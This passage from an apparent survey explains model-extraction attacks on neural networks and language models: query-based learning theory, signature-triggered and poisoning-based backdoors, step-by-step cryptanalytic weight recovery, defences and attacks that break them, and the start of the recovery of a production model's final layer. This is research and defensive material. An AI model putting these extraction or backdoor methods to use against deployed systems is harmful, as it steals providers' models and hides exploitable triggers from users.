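"Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The argument holds even if the attacker chooses every query.

The obstacle is computing time, since the answers contain enough information. As with AES, a fairly small number of answers is enough to identify the key, but there are too many keys to try. Servedio notes that, more generally, a learner with unlimited time needs only a modest number of examples to learn any function that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

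Because the obstacle is computational, the proof needs an assumption about what computers cannot do quickly. If P equalled NP, so that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, an efficient algorithm could find the key. The usual assumption is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function.

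Cipher designers want this unpredictability, but a trained model is meant to respond well to inputs that were not among its training examples, which it can do only if regularities connect one answer to another. A copier can try to exploit the same regularities. This is a reason to expect copying to be possible, but not a proof, because a function's regularities can be very hard to find.

### The advantage of choosing the inputs

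Finding regularities is often much easier for someone who can choose the inputs. Servedio discusses functions with many yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which affect the output. If ten out of 1,000 do, the fastest known method for an attacker who sees only random examples takes about 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ steps.

An attacker who can choose the inputs starts with two that give different answers and changes one into the other a few bits at a time. The answer must flip somewhere along the way, and the bit that flips it is one the function depends on. The attacker can find that bit in about ten queries by halving the gap between the two inputs each time. Once the attacker knows all ten bits the function depends on, a codebook with one row for each of their 1,024 combinations captures the whole function.

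Queries also help against errors. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of bits in some secret set are switched on, but one answer in ten is wrong at random. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can find the set from random examples. This is the noisy parity problem. An attacker who can make queries switches on one bit at a time, repeats each query and takes the majority answer. (This works only if the errors change from one query to the next.)

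### Recovering an attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use units called attention heads to determine how much each token influences the processing of another. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover all the weights of a simplified model with one head.

The model's input is a list of N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers. A d × d grid of weights, W, gives each token a score that depends on the last token. The softmax turns the scores into shares α₁, …, α<sub>N</sub> that add up to 1. A second set of d weights, v, reduces each token to a single value, and the output is the average of these values weighted by the shares:

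f(x₁, …, x<sub>N</sub>) = α₁(x₁ · v) + … + α<sub>N</sub>(x<sub>N</sub> · v)

The attacker can submit any vectors but sees only the output. The method has two stages:

1. Submit one token at a time. A single token gets all the attention, so W has no effect and the output is x · v. With d queries of this kind, the attacker learns v.
2. Submit pairs of tokens chosen so that the difference between their scores is a single entry of W. The output lies between the two tokens' values, which the attacker can now calculate, and its position between them reveals the first token's share, α. The score difference is then ln(α / (1 − α)).

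For example, suppose d = 2, v = (2, 1), and the top-left entry of W is 1.1, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker submits the tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0), whose values are 4 and 2, and receives 3.5. This is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4, so α is 0.75 and the unknown entry is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.1.

Stage 2 takes one query for each of the d² entries of W, so the total is d² + d. (If some weights in v are zero, the attacker has to use slightly different pairs.) For a width of 4,096, which is realistic for a language model, the total is 16.8 million queries. In practice W is usually simpler, because it is the product of two narrow grids. If these are 128 numbers wide, the number of queries is proportional to 128 × 4,096, or about 524,000.

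A provider might round the outputs or add some noise. This causes the largest errors in the calculated score differences when a share is close to 0 or 1. Shares of 0.999 and 0.9999, for instance, correspond to score differences of 6.9 and 9.2. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore scale the inputs to keep the shares between about 0.38 and 0.62, where a small error in a share causes only a small error in the score difference. The number of queries still grows only as d², although the proof needs limits on the size of the weights, and the permitted noise shrinks as d grows. Under stronger assumptions, the attacker can recover everything but the overall scale of v even if they see only whether the model's output is positive. They vary an input until the answer flips, and calculate the weight from the point where it does.

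In a transformer, a small ReLU network follows the attention. If it has no biases, the attacker can cancel its effect by submitting each input and its negative, then subtracting one output from the other. Negating the input doesn't change the attention shares, and since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the ReLU drops out. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume the attacker has a separate algorithm for recovering the ReLU network itself.

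The setting of these proofs is still very different from that of a commercial language model. A customer can submit only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not arbitrary vectors, and the output of each head passes through many further layers before the customer sees a result.

### Language models of low rank

An attacker who wants only a model's behaviour needs its probabilities, not its weights. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn these probabilities for a whole family of language models. The attacker supplies the beginning of a text, called a history, and receives a random continuation, called a future, much as most users of language models do.

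The family consists of models for which a few histories reveal the rest. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Future | After history A | After history B | After history C |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| snow | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Column C is halfway between A and B, so an attacker who knows this and has the first two columns doesn't need the third. The rank of a table is the number of columns needed to produce all the others as weighted sums, so this table has rank two. A language model has rank S if the table of all its histories and futures has rank S or less wherever the text is split between the two. A hidden Markov model, an early type of language model, moves at random between S hidden states and produces a token at each step. Its rank is always S or less.

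Liu and Moitra prove that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. For any small error η, the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − η. When it succeeds, the probability that the copy assigns to any set of texts is within η of the original's. The attacker can then generate as many texts as they like from the copy without further queries.

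For each length of text, the algorithm finds up to S histories that can stand in for all the others, and works out how the weights in the sums change when the text grows by one token. With a rank of 10, a vocabulary of 100 and texts of 20 tokens, it stores about 200,000 such weights. A table of all the texts would have 10⁴⁰ rows. The main difficulty is that small errors can multiply with each new token. Liu and Moitra prevent this by moving the estimated probabilities back to the nearest permissible ones after every step.

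Real language models seem to have a similar structure in their logits. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures for a range of openly available models. Low-rank tables approximated them well, and the approximation did not get worse as the tables grew. The structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early in training.

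In another experiment, they wrote a prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then continued the original prompt using only the model's outputs for the unrelated ones. The continuations were coherent, and closer to the model's real behaviour than continuations from versions saved earlier in its training.

In theory, even a model whose logits have rank 2 can contain a noisy parity problem, so an attacker who only collects samples may fail to copy it. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an attacker who can choose queries can learn such a model efficiently if the provider returns the logits for every possible next token. The algorithm works even if the logits have only approximately low rank.

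However, the approximation has to improve much faster than it does in practice. The theorem requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/dᶜ for some large constant c. On OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues found that it fell as about 1/d⁰·¹. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times as high, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover real language models. A simplified version of the algorithm did produce a crude copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. One sentence the copy generated was "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

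### Different weights for the same answers

A transformer layer usually has many attention heads and adds their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the answers of such a layer do not always determine its weights. In their example, all the heads have the same W, so they distribute their attention identically and only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. If two heads have v = (1.8, 0.9) and v = (0.2, 0.1), changing both vectors to (1, 0.5) leaves the answer to every query the same, because the sum is still (2, 1).

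This doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the layer's behaviour, because any way of dividing (2, 1) between the heads gives the right output for every input. The ambiguity is like that of doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it, and it matters only to someone who wants the provider's actual parameters.

The example is also a special case, since trained heads are unlikely to share exactly the same W. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the answers determine the weights, apart from the order of the heads, if each head works in a separate part of the input space. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can copy the behaviour of a layer with many heads, or even whether any procedure can always decide if two such layers behave identically.

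### Networks that compute ciphers

No copying method can work efficiently for all neural networks, because some networks compute ciphers. If a and b are bits, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it computes logical AND. Computing 1 − a flips a bit, which is logical NOT. These two operations are enough to build any digital circuit, including one for AES. Someone who queried a network containing AES with only bits as inputs would face the same problem as someone attacking AES.

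But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, and these might reveal more than bits do. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) rules this out with a construction that adds two layers. The network first rounds each input to a bit according to its sign. A combination of ReLUs cannot jump from 0 to 1, so the rounding fails in a narrow band around zero. The network therefore also detects inputs in that band and lowers the output by an amount the attacker can calculate. As a result, no query reveals more than a query made of bits would.

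One theorem assumes that moderate-sized ReLU networks with L hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output) can compute a pseudorandom function. If they can, no efficient algorithm can use queries to learn every moderate-sized network with L + 2 hidden layers, even with an average squared error of 1/16 over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Always guessing ½ for an output that is either 0 or 1 gives an error of 1/4.

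One known pseudorandom function needs only four layers, which puts the limit at six hidden layers. Its security depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography. An efficient algorithm can learn any ReLU network with a single hidden layer from queries. Chen and colleagues left open the cases between one and six hidden layers.

Commercial models have far more than six layers, so no copying method can be guaranteed to work on every network of that size. A particular trained model may still be easy to copy, because the theorem concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and its proof uses networks deliberately built to contain a cryptographic function.

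### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A network can also be easy to copy on almost all inputs and still have behaviour that no copier will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, so that a slight change to any application, such as in the last digits of the amount requested, will get it approved.

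The backdoor uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, while anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not produce one. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature, and checks the signature while the original model computes its answer. If the signature is valid, the backdoor overrides the answer. If each message has only one valid signature, 128 bits long, a random query has a one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of triggering the backdoor.

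Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm that can query both the original and the altered model will find even one input on which they differ. This remains true if the algorithm can read the altered model's weights, although someone who read them might notice the signature check. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help either, because a signature for one message is no use for another.

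A copy could therefore lack the backdoor and still have perfect measured fidelity, because it would agree with the original on every query that anyone without the key will ever make. This wouldn't matter to a thief who wants a model for assessing loans, but someone who copies the model to look for weaknesses would miss the most serious one.

For some simple networks with a random first layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that is undetectable even with full access to the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who recovered the exact weights of such a network would copy the backdoor without knowing it. Later researchers extended undetectable backdoors to a class of language models, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They needed a much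 stronger cryptographic assumption, and in their setting even an honest model has to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

### Hard functions and ordinary training

In these constructions, a designer chooses the weights or the random numbers to hide a secret. Most of a language model's behaviour, however, comes from training on examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only by adding labelled examples to the training data. If the finished model follows the hidden rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples. Anyone with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use labels alone to install a rule that is infeasible to learn.

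Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the models had to respond with a fixed phrase whenever a list satisfied a secret rule. Under the simple rule, the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. Under the cipher-like rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up and divide by 1,024, and the remainder had to be at least 512. Kaneko also trained a second copy of each model to recover the rule from labelled examples. These are the results with 10,000 examples that satisfied the rule:

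| Accuracy (50% is chance) | Simple rule | Cipher-like rule |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Backdoored model, new examples | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Model trained to recover the rule, new examples | 85–93% | 48–51% |

The models learned the simple rule, and so did the models trained to recover it. They memorised most of the training examples for the cipher-like rule but learned nothing that helped with new ones. That rule is too small to be secure as a cipher, but it is hard to learn with the kind of training used for neural networks.

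Ordinary training is thus unlikely to produce the networks that make copying infeasible in theory. But Kaneko's argument doesn't show that copying takes little data, because it assumes that the learner has as many examples as the original training used, and of the same kind. For a language model, that could mean a dataset comparable to its entire training set. Experiments are needed to find out how much less an attacker can manage with.

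During training, a model can also memorise facts that do not follow from anything else it has learned, much as Kaneko's models memorised the labels of the cipher-like rule. A phone number memorised by a language model is like a single row in a codebook. A copier cannot work it out from the model's other answers, and will get it only through a query that makes the model output it.

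## Experiments that recover the weights of small neural networks

Since 2020, cryptographers have recovered the weights of neural networks by adapting methods for attacking ciphers. The networks are small, and most are classifiers of handwritten digits or tiny photographs that the researchers trained themselves. One copy from 2020 matches the original's weights to eleven decimal places.

### Copying a model as a chosen-plaintext attack

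In 2020, Carlini and colleagues argued that copying a model is "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise". An attacker can choose inputs to a model and study its outputs to find the weights, much as an attacker can choose plaintexts and study their encryptions to find a cipher's key. Ciphers and neural networks also have similar structures, since a cipher such as AES puts each block through a series of rounds and a network puts its input through a series of layers.

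*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison between block ciphers and neural networks. A cipher round combines linear operations on the whole block with S-boxes, small fixed tables that replace a few bits at a time. A network's activation functions correspond to the S-boxes. In both cases the non-linear parts are public and the secret numbers are in the linear parts. But AES derives all its secret round keys from a key of at most 256 bits, while even a small network can have 100,000 unknown weights.

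Cryptographers took decades to learn how to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, although this was their main goal. Nobody trains neural networks to withstand such attacks, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be "deeply surprising" if networks were not vulnerable to them. Not every network can be vulnerable, since some networks compute ciphers, but it is plausible that networks produced by ordinary training are.

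Carlini and colleagues name three differences between the two problems:

- Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if someone can merely tell its outputs from random ones. For someone copying a model this would be worthless, and only recovering the parameters counts.
- A block cipher is reversible, while a network may take in hundreds of numbers and return only one. A closer counterpart is a message authentication code, a keyed function that condenses a message into a short tag. But designers of these codes try to stop anyone finding two messages with the same tag, whereas a classifier is supposed to give many pictures the same label.
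- Ciphers use exact arithmetic on bits, while networks compute with rounded real numbers. Carlini and colleagues call this the largest difference in practice, because much of their method would be simpler without rounding errors.

Choosing the inputs makes a great difference for networks too. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1993 proof by Blum and Rivest about someone who has only a list of inputs and outputs that another person picked. Deciding whether any network with three units fits the list is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general.

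### What queries reveal about one unit

Suppose a black box contains a single ReLU unit and computes

f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x − 1)

The attacker knows that there is one unit but not the numbers 3, 2 and −1. Four queries return f(0) = 0, f(0.25) = 0, f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 9. The slope is 0 between the first two inputs and 6 between the last two. The line through the last two points is 6x − 3, which reaches zero at x = 0.5, so the graph bends there. The attacker can now predict the output for any input, such as f(0.7) = 1.2 and f(100) = 597. No codebook could list every input, because there are infinitely many.

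The bend and the slope change determine the unit only up to scale. The functions 6 max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 6x − 3) give the same outputs as the original, so no query can show which one the network uses. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it creates the same harmless ambiguity.

When a network has several inputs, the attacker can measure the slope change in each direction. For 3 max(0, 2x + y − 1), the slope changes by 6 in the x direction and by 3 in the y direction, the same 2 to 1 ratio as the unit's two weights. For a picture with 784 pixels, 784 measurements give all the weights into one unit, up to a common factor. Researchers call this list of weights the unit's signature.

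The common factor could be negative, which would swap the inputs that turn the unit on with those that turn it off. In the example, the graph is flat where the unit is off, but in a larger network the slopes of other units hide this. The function 3 max(0, 1 − 2x) + 6x − 3 has the same outputs as the original f, but its unit is on to the left of the bend, and the rest of the network supplies the 6x − 3. The attacker therefore has to find the sign of each unit in a separate step.

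### Working through the layers

The published attacks recover a network one layer at a time:

1. The attacker looks for inputs at which the slope of the output changes abruptly. At each of these, some unit is switching on or off.
2. From the slope changes in different directions, the attacker calculates the signatures of the units in the first layer.
3. The attacker determines each unit's sign.
4. The attacker can now calculate the first layer's output for any input, and treats the second layer as if it were the first.

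The final layer has no ReLU, so ordinary linear equations are enough to recover it.

Deeper layers are harder to recover for several reasons. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the attacker cannot give the second layer arbitrary inputs. A unit that is off outputs zero, so the attacker cannot recover the weights of its outgoing connections until they find an input that turns it on. Any error in recovering one layer also affects the calculations for all the layers after it.

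The signs were the main obstacle at first. Each unit in a layer can have either sign, so a layer of 20 units has about a million combinations and one of 256 units about 10⁷⁷. In most networks, the 2020 method had to try the combinations one by one.

### Non-linearity in ciphers and networks

Neural networks and ciphers are both non-linear, so non-linearity alone does not make a network harder to copy than a cipher. Ciphers have to be non-linear because a linear one would be easy to reconstruct. If the S-boxes of AES were linear, the whole cipher under one key would be an affine function of 128 bits, and an attacker could recover it from 129 chosen blocks.

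Non-linearity makes no difference to an attacker who can build a complete codebook. The attacker who wrote down the table of the 3-bit cipher needed seven queries, and would have needed seven whatever rule produced the outputs. Non-linearity would also make no difference for a network with only eight possible inputs. Real networks have too many possible inputs to list. For example, a 28 × 28-pixel picture with 256 shades of grey has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. A copier therefore has to exploit the structure of the network, and the type of non-linearity matters only in that case.

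Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, consider this the most crucial difference between networks and ciphers. Cipher designers make sure that changing even one bit of a block alters what happens in a large number of S-boxes. In a ReLU network, a small enough change to the input leaves every unit on or off as it was. The network then behaves exactly like a linear function:

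f(x + δ) = f(x) + F<sub>x</sub>δ

Here δ is the small change and F<sub>x</sub> is a grid of slopes that stays constant within one linear piece of the function. This piecewise-linear form helps the attacker, who can measure the slopes on one piece and then cross a boundary to the next, where usually only one unit has switched. A cipher doesn't allow such small changes, because each bit must be 0 or 1.

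Work on ciphers themselves supports this explanation. Kim and Lee (2026) recount in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* that Gérault and colleagues studied ReLU networks that compute block ciphers and showed that inputs other than 0 and 1 expose the first round key. Gérault's group also proposed a protective transformation with a proof of security. Kim and Lee then recovered the second round key of the unprotected version, and they describe an attack on a protected version of AES. The attack involves floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use for real numbers.

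### From one hidden layer to eight

The largest network that Carlini and colleagues copied in 2020 recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units, one output and 100,480 weights. The attack took less than an hour and used about 3 million (2²¹·⁵) queries, or about 30 per weight. The largest error was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ in any weight and about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the output. On the same architecture, the earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues had used 1.2 million queries and left output errors of up to 34.

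The deeper networks in the 2020 experiments were much smaller. The one with three hidden layers had 1,110 parameters and at most 20 units in each hidden layer.

In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs without trying every combination. They changed the input slightly, in a direction that affects one unit much more than the others in its layer. The change reaches the output if the unit is on, but the ReLU blocks it if the unit is off. A single comparison can give the wrong sign, so they used 200 inputs for each unit.

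The test network sorts the colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. It has eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. The program found the signs for all 2,048 hidden units in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

The experiment did not recover the whole network. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) objects that it took the signatures as already known, and that the existing method for finding signatures did not work in such deep layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe the experiment as a sign-recovery attack, but their abstract presents it as a demonstration of extracting all the parameters. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* ran signature recovery and sign recovery together in 2024. Signature recovery was the bottleneck, and the attack got no further than the third layer.

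Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. In deep layers, the attacker's measurements often provided too few independent equations to determine a signature. The attack also misclassified creases from later layers as belonging to the layer being recovered. After correcting both problems, they copied trained networks with eight hidden layers using only queries and answers.

These networks had only eight units in each hidden layer. The one for handwritten digits had about 6,700 weights, a fifteenth as many as the single-layer network of 2020. The attack recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. In the notation for functional equivalence, ε is 0.00036 (as a relative error) and δ is 0.27. The copy is much less complete than the one from 2020, which was accurate on every input.

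### Copying from labels alone

All these attacks need the network's numerical output, which providers often withhold. An attacker who sees only hard labels cannot measure slopes, and so cannot detect a bend directly. They can still find the inputs at which the label changes, which is enough in principle to recover the weights.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x and y, and answers "yes" whenever y is greater than 3 max(0, 2x − 1). For any fixed x, the attacker can find the value of y at which the answer changes by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Twenty queries narrow the range to a millionth of its original size. The line along which the answer changes is the graph of the unit, flat up to x = 0.5 and rising with a slope of 6 after that. The attacker can therefore find the same bend from labels as from numerical output, but needs more queries.

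An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries, because each label carries little information. A label from a set of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits, so determining a million unrelated weights to 20 bits each would take at least 6 million labels, whatever the method.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* presented the first attack of this kind on ReLU networks in 2024. Its experiments used networks with up to 100,000 parameters and took a few hours on one processor core. The number of parameters is misleading because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the networks had at most four hidden units, so nearly all the parameters belonged to connections from the inputs. The time needed to find the signs also grew exponentially.

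Later in 2024, Carlini and colleagues published a method that follows the boundary between two labels until the boundary bends, where the input is also on a crease. They reported that the method worked on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They also argued that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

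Ito and colleagues dispute both claims in a 2025 paper on units that are on for practically every input and so never produce a bend that the attacker can find. Carlini and colleagues had considered these units rare, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found none in their trained network, but Ito and colleagues found them in accurate trained networks. The number of queries needed to switch some units grew exponentially with depth.

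An attacker can ignore a unit that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a unit that is always on affects every later layer, so an attacker who leaves it out will calculate the wrong inputs for the next layer and cannot continue. Ito and colleagues conclude that extraction from hard labels does not always take polynomial time. As a partial remedy, they propose working out the missing unit's effect from the creases of the following layer. The resulting copy agrees with the original whenever the unit is on, which is nearly always.

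The second objection, as Ito and colleagues pointed out in September 2026, is that the program that found the signs in trained networks in the 2024 experiments had access to the networks' internal states. It showed that the principle works, but an attacker with only queries could not have run it. An updated version of the 2024 paper includes a demonstration that uses only labels, but it targets an artificial network whose weights do not come from training.

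Ito and colleagues' 2026 method calculates the signs from measurements the attacker has already made. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, it got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers, excluding units that were always on or always off. The researchers then copied trained networks from start to finish using only labels. These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and classified either handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing.

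Every copy gave the same label as its original on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random numbers from a normal distribution, so the result does not measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures.

### Smooth activation functions

These attacks seemed to depend on the ReLU's sharp bend. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues wrote that any activation function that is not piecewise linear would prevent their attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues excluded the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, because it has no sharp bends to find.

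The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid activations determine its architecture and weights, apart from changes that do not affect its behaviour. His proof assumed that the output for every input was known, and gave no practical way to calculate the weights.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, CRYPTO 2026) extended the attack to the sigmoid and many other functions, including GELU and SiLU, smooth variants of the ReLU that are common in language models. These functions curve only in a narrow zone and are almost straight on either side. SiLU, for example, turns 10 into 9.9995 and −10 into −0.0005, where the ReLU would give 10 and 0. The attacker can compare the two nearly straight parts and measure how the function curves between them.

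Asselineau and colleagues found signatures easier to recover for several of these functions than for the ReLU. They could also identify an activation function they did not know in advance. They conclude that neither using a smooth activation function nor keeping the function secret is an effective protection.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, point out that the method needs very precise outputs and may recover only some of the parameters. They found that smooth networks are easier to copy when a service computes on protected data, so that the provider never sees the customer's input. The arithmetic in these systems uses whole numbers of limited size, which wrap around like an odometer when they get too large, making the output jump. Zhang and colleagues used these jumps in place of the ReLU's bends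 to recover all the parameters of smooth networks at much lower precision.

The PReLU is a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative totals by a small learned number instead of replacing them with zero. It still has a sharp bend, so the attacker can find signatures much as before. But the usual methods for finding signs rely on a unit outputting zero when it is off, and a PReLU unit does not. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore developed new methods that recover the sign together with the learned number. They tested their attack on several networks, including some trained on MNIST, and also got it to work when the attacker sees only the probabilities of the top few labels.

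### Networks of unknown architecture

In nearly all the experiments before 2026, the attacker knew the network's architecture, so a company could hope to protect a model by keeping its architecture secret.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can work out a network's architecture while recovering its weights. The attacker guesses the width of a layer, continues the attack, and checks whether the results make sense. If a layer has four units and the attacker assumes six, the weights recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, for the connections from the two units that do not exist. Shen and colleagues copied a range of fully connected ReLU networks with this method, including some with layers wider than their inputs. The attack requires the network's raw numerical output.

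Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Each unit in such a network takes input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply to every patch. A unit's signature is therefore zero outside its patch, and the pattern of zeros reveals the size and spacing of the patches. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from both raw outputs and labels, with only a few extra queries.

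These results make the attacks more realistic, because they remove the counterpart of Kerckhoffs' assumption.

### Defences

Attackers measure slopes by comparing the outputs for nearly identical inputs, so rounding the outputs is an obvious defence. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that rounding to the nearest multiple of 2⁻³¹ (about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰), a change too small for users to notice, stops the 2020 attack. But when they adapted the attack to the rounding, it recovered models again.

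Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented what they called the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. Their method, TraintoDefend, trains a network so that units in the same layer have similar weights and are harder to tell apart. Protecting the first layer can be enough, because the attacks must recover it before the others. In their experiments, existing attacks failed to copy the protected networks within 48 hours.

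In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, reported a modified attack on six protected MNIST networks. It recovered all the signatures in the protected layer, with errors of at most one part in 5 million, whereas the older attack had recovered none. They did not measure the accuracy of a complete copy, but the only barrier the defence had added was to the recovery of signatures in that layer.

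Both defences had worked against an attacker who did not know about them. Under Kerckhoffs' assumption, such a test would not count for a cipher. Wu and colleagues argue that defences of neural networks should be tested against attackers who adapt to those defences. They did not examine measures outside the network, such as limiting the number of queries or watching for suspicious ones.

### What the attacks require

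In these experiments, the attacker has more freedom than most services would allow. The attacker can submit any real numbers as input, including values that no picture contains. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a service that accepts only such files would prevent the tiny changes to the input that the attacks depend on.

The networks are also small by current standards. Their sizes show how depth, width and access to the output have limited one another:

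| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Answers | Recovered from queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 of 128 units | about 100,000 | numerical | all weights |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | 8 of 256 units | about 1.2 million | numerical | signs, with signatures given |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 3 of 256 units, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | labels | not the signs |
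| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 8 of 8 units | about 7,000 to 25,000 | numerical | almost all weights |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 6 of 16 units | about 14,000 | labels | all units except those almost always off |

Even the largest of these has only about one parameter for every 300,000 in Llama 3.1 405B.

The attacks also require high numerical precision. Most of the experiments use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, while many large models run on 16-bit numbers with only two or three. For example, if a unit computes f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x − 1), a step of 0.001 past the bend changes its output from 0 to 0.006, which gives the correct slope of 6. If the output is rounded to two decimal places, the attacker sees 0.01 and calculates a slope of 10. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the query attacks do not apply to the larger convolutional networks studied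 there, which use 16-bit numbers and have layers that widen.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) measured how arithmetic precision affects the recovery of weights from parts of real language models. They isolated single blocks, each of which multiplies two functions of its input, and queried them directly. With 64-bit arithmetic, they recovered most of a block from each of six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Each copy contained about 6.7 million weights, and the typical error in its outputs was less than 0.001%.

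A similar test on Llama-3.2-1B relied on the model storing its weights as 16-bit numbers. These numbers can take only a limited set of values, so a slightly wrong estimate often rounds to the right one. After rounding, 81% of 9.4 million recovered weights were exactly correct.

The results were much worse when the arithmetic used 16 bits. For part of a Qwen block, the typical output error rose to 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights were exact. Rounding only the returned numbers also made the results worse, with typical errors from 0.8% for 32-bit numbers to 8% for one 16-bit format. So the copies could behave roughly like the originals even when most of their weights were wrong.

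The attacks used 9.9 to 28.5 million queries per block. At 10 to 100 milliseconds per query, attacking one block would take between 27 hours and 33 days. But a customer of a language model cannot query a block directly, and Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem.

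## Recovering one layer of commercial language models

In early 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed the weights in the last layer of ada and babbage, two language models that OpenAI was then selling access to, for less than $20 in query fees (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Their attack started at the output, whereas the attacks on small networks start at the input and work through the layers. OpenAI and Google have changed their interfaces in response, so the attack no longer works as published.

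### Why logits reveal the hidden size

Most of a language model's layers serve to turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a grid of weights, W, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

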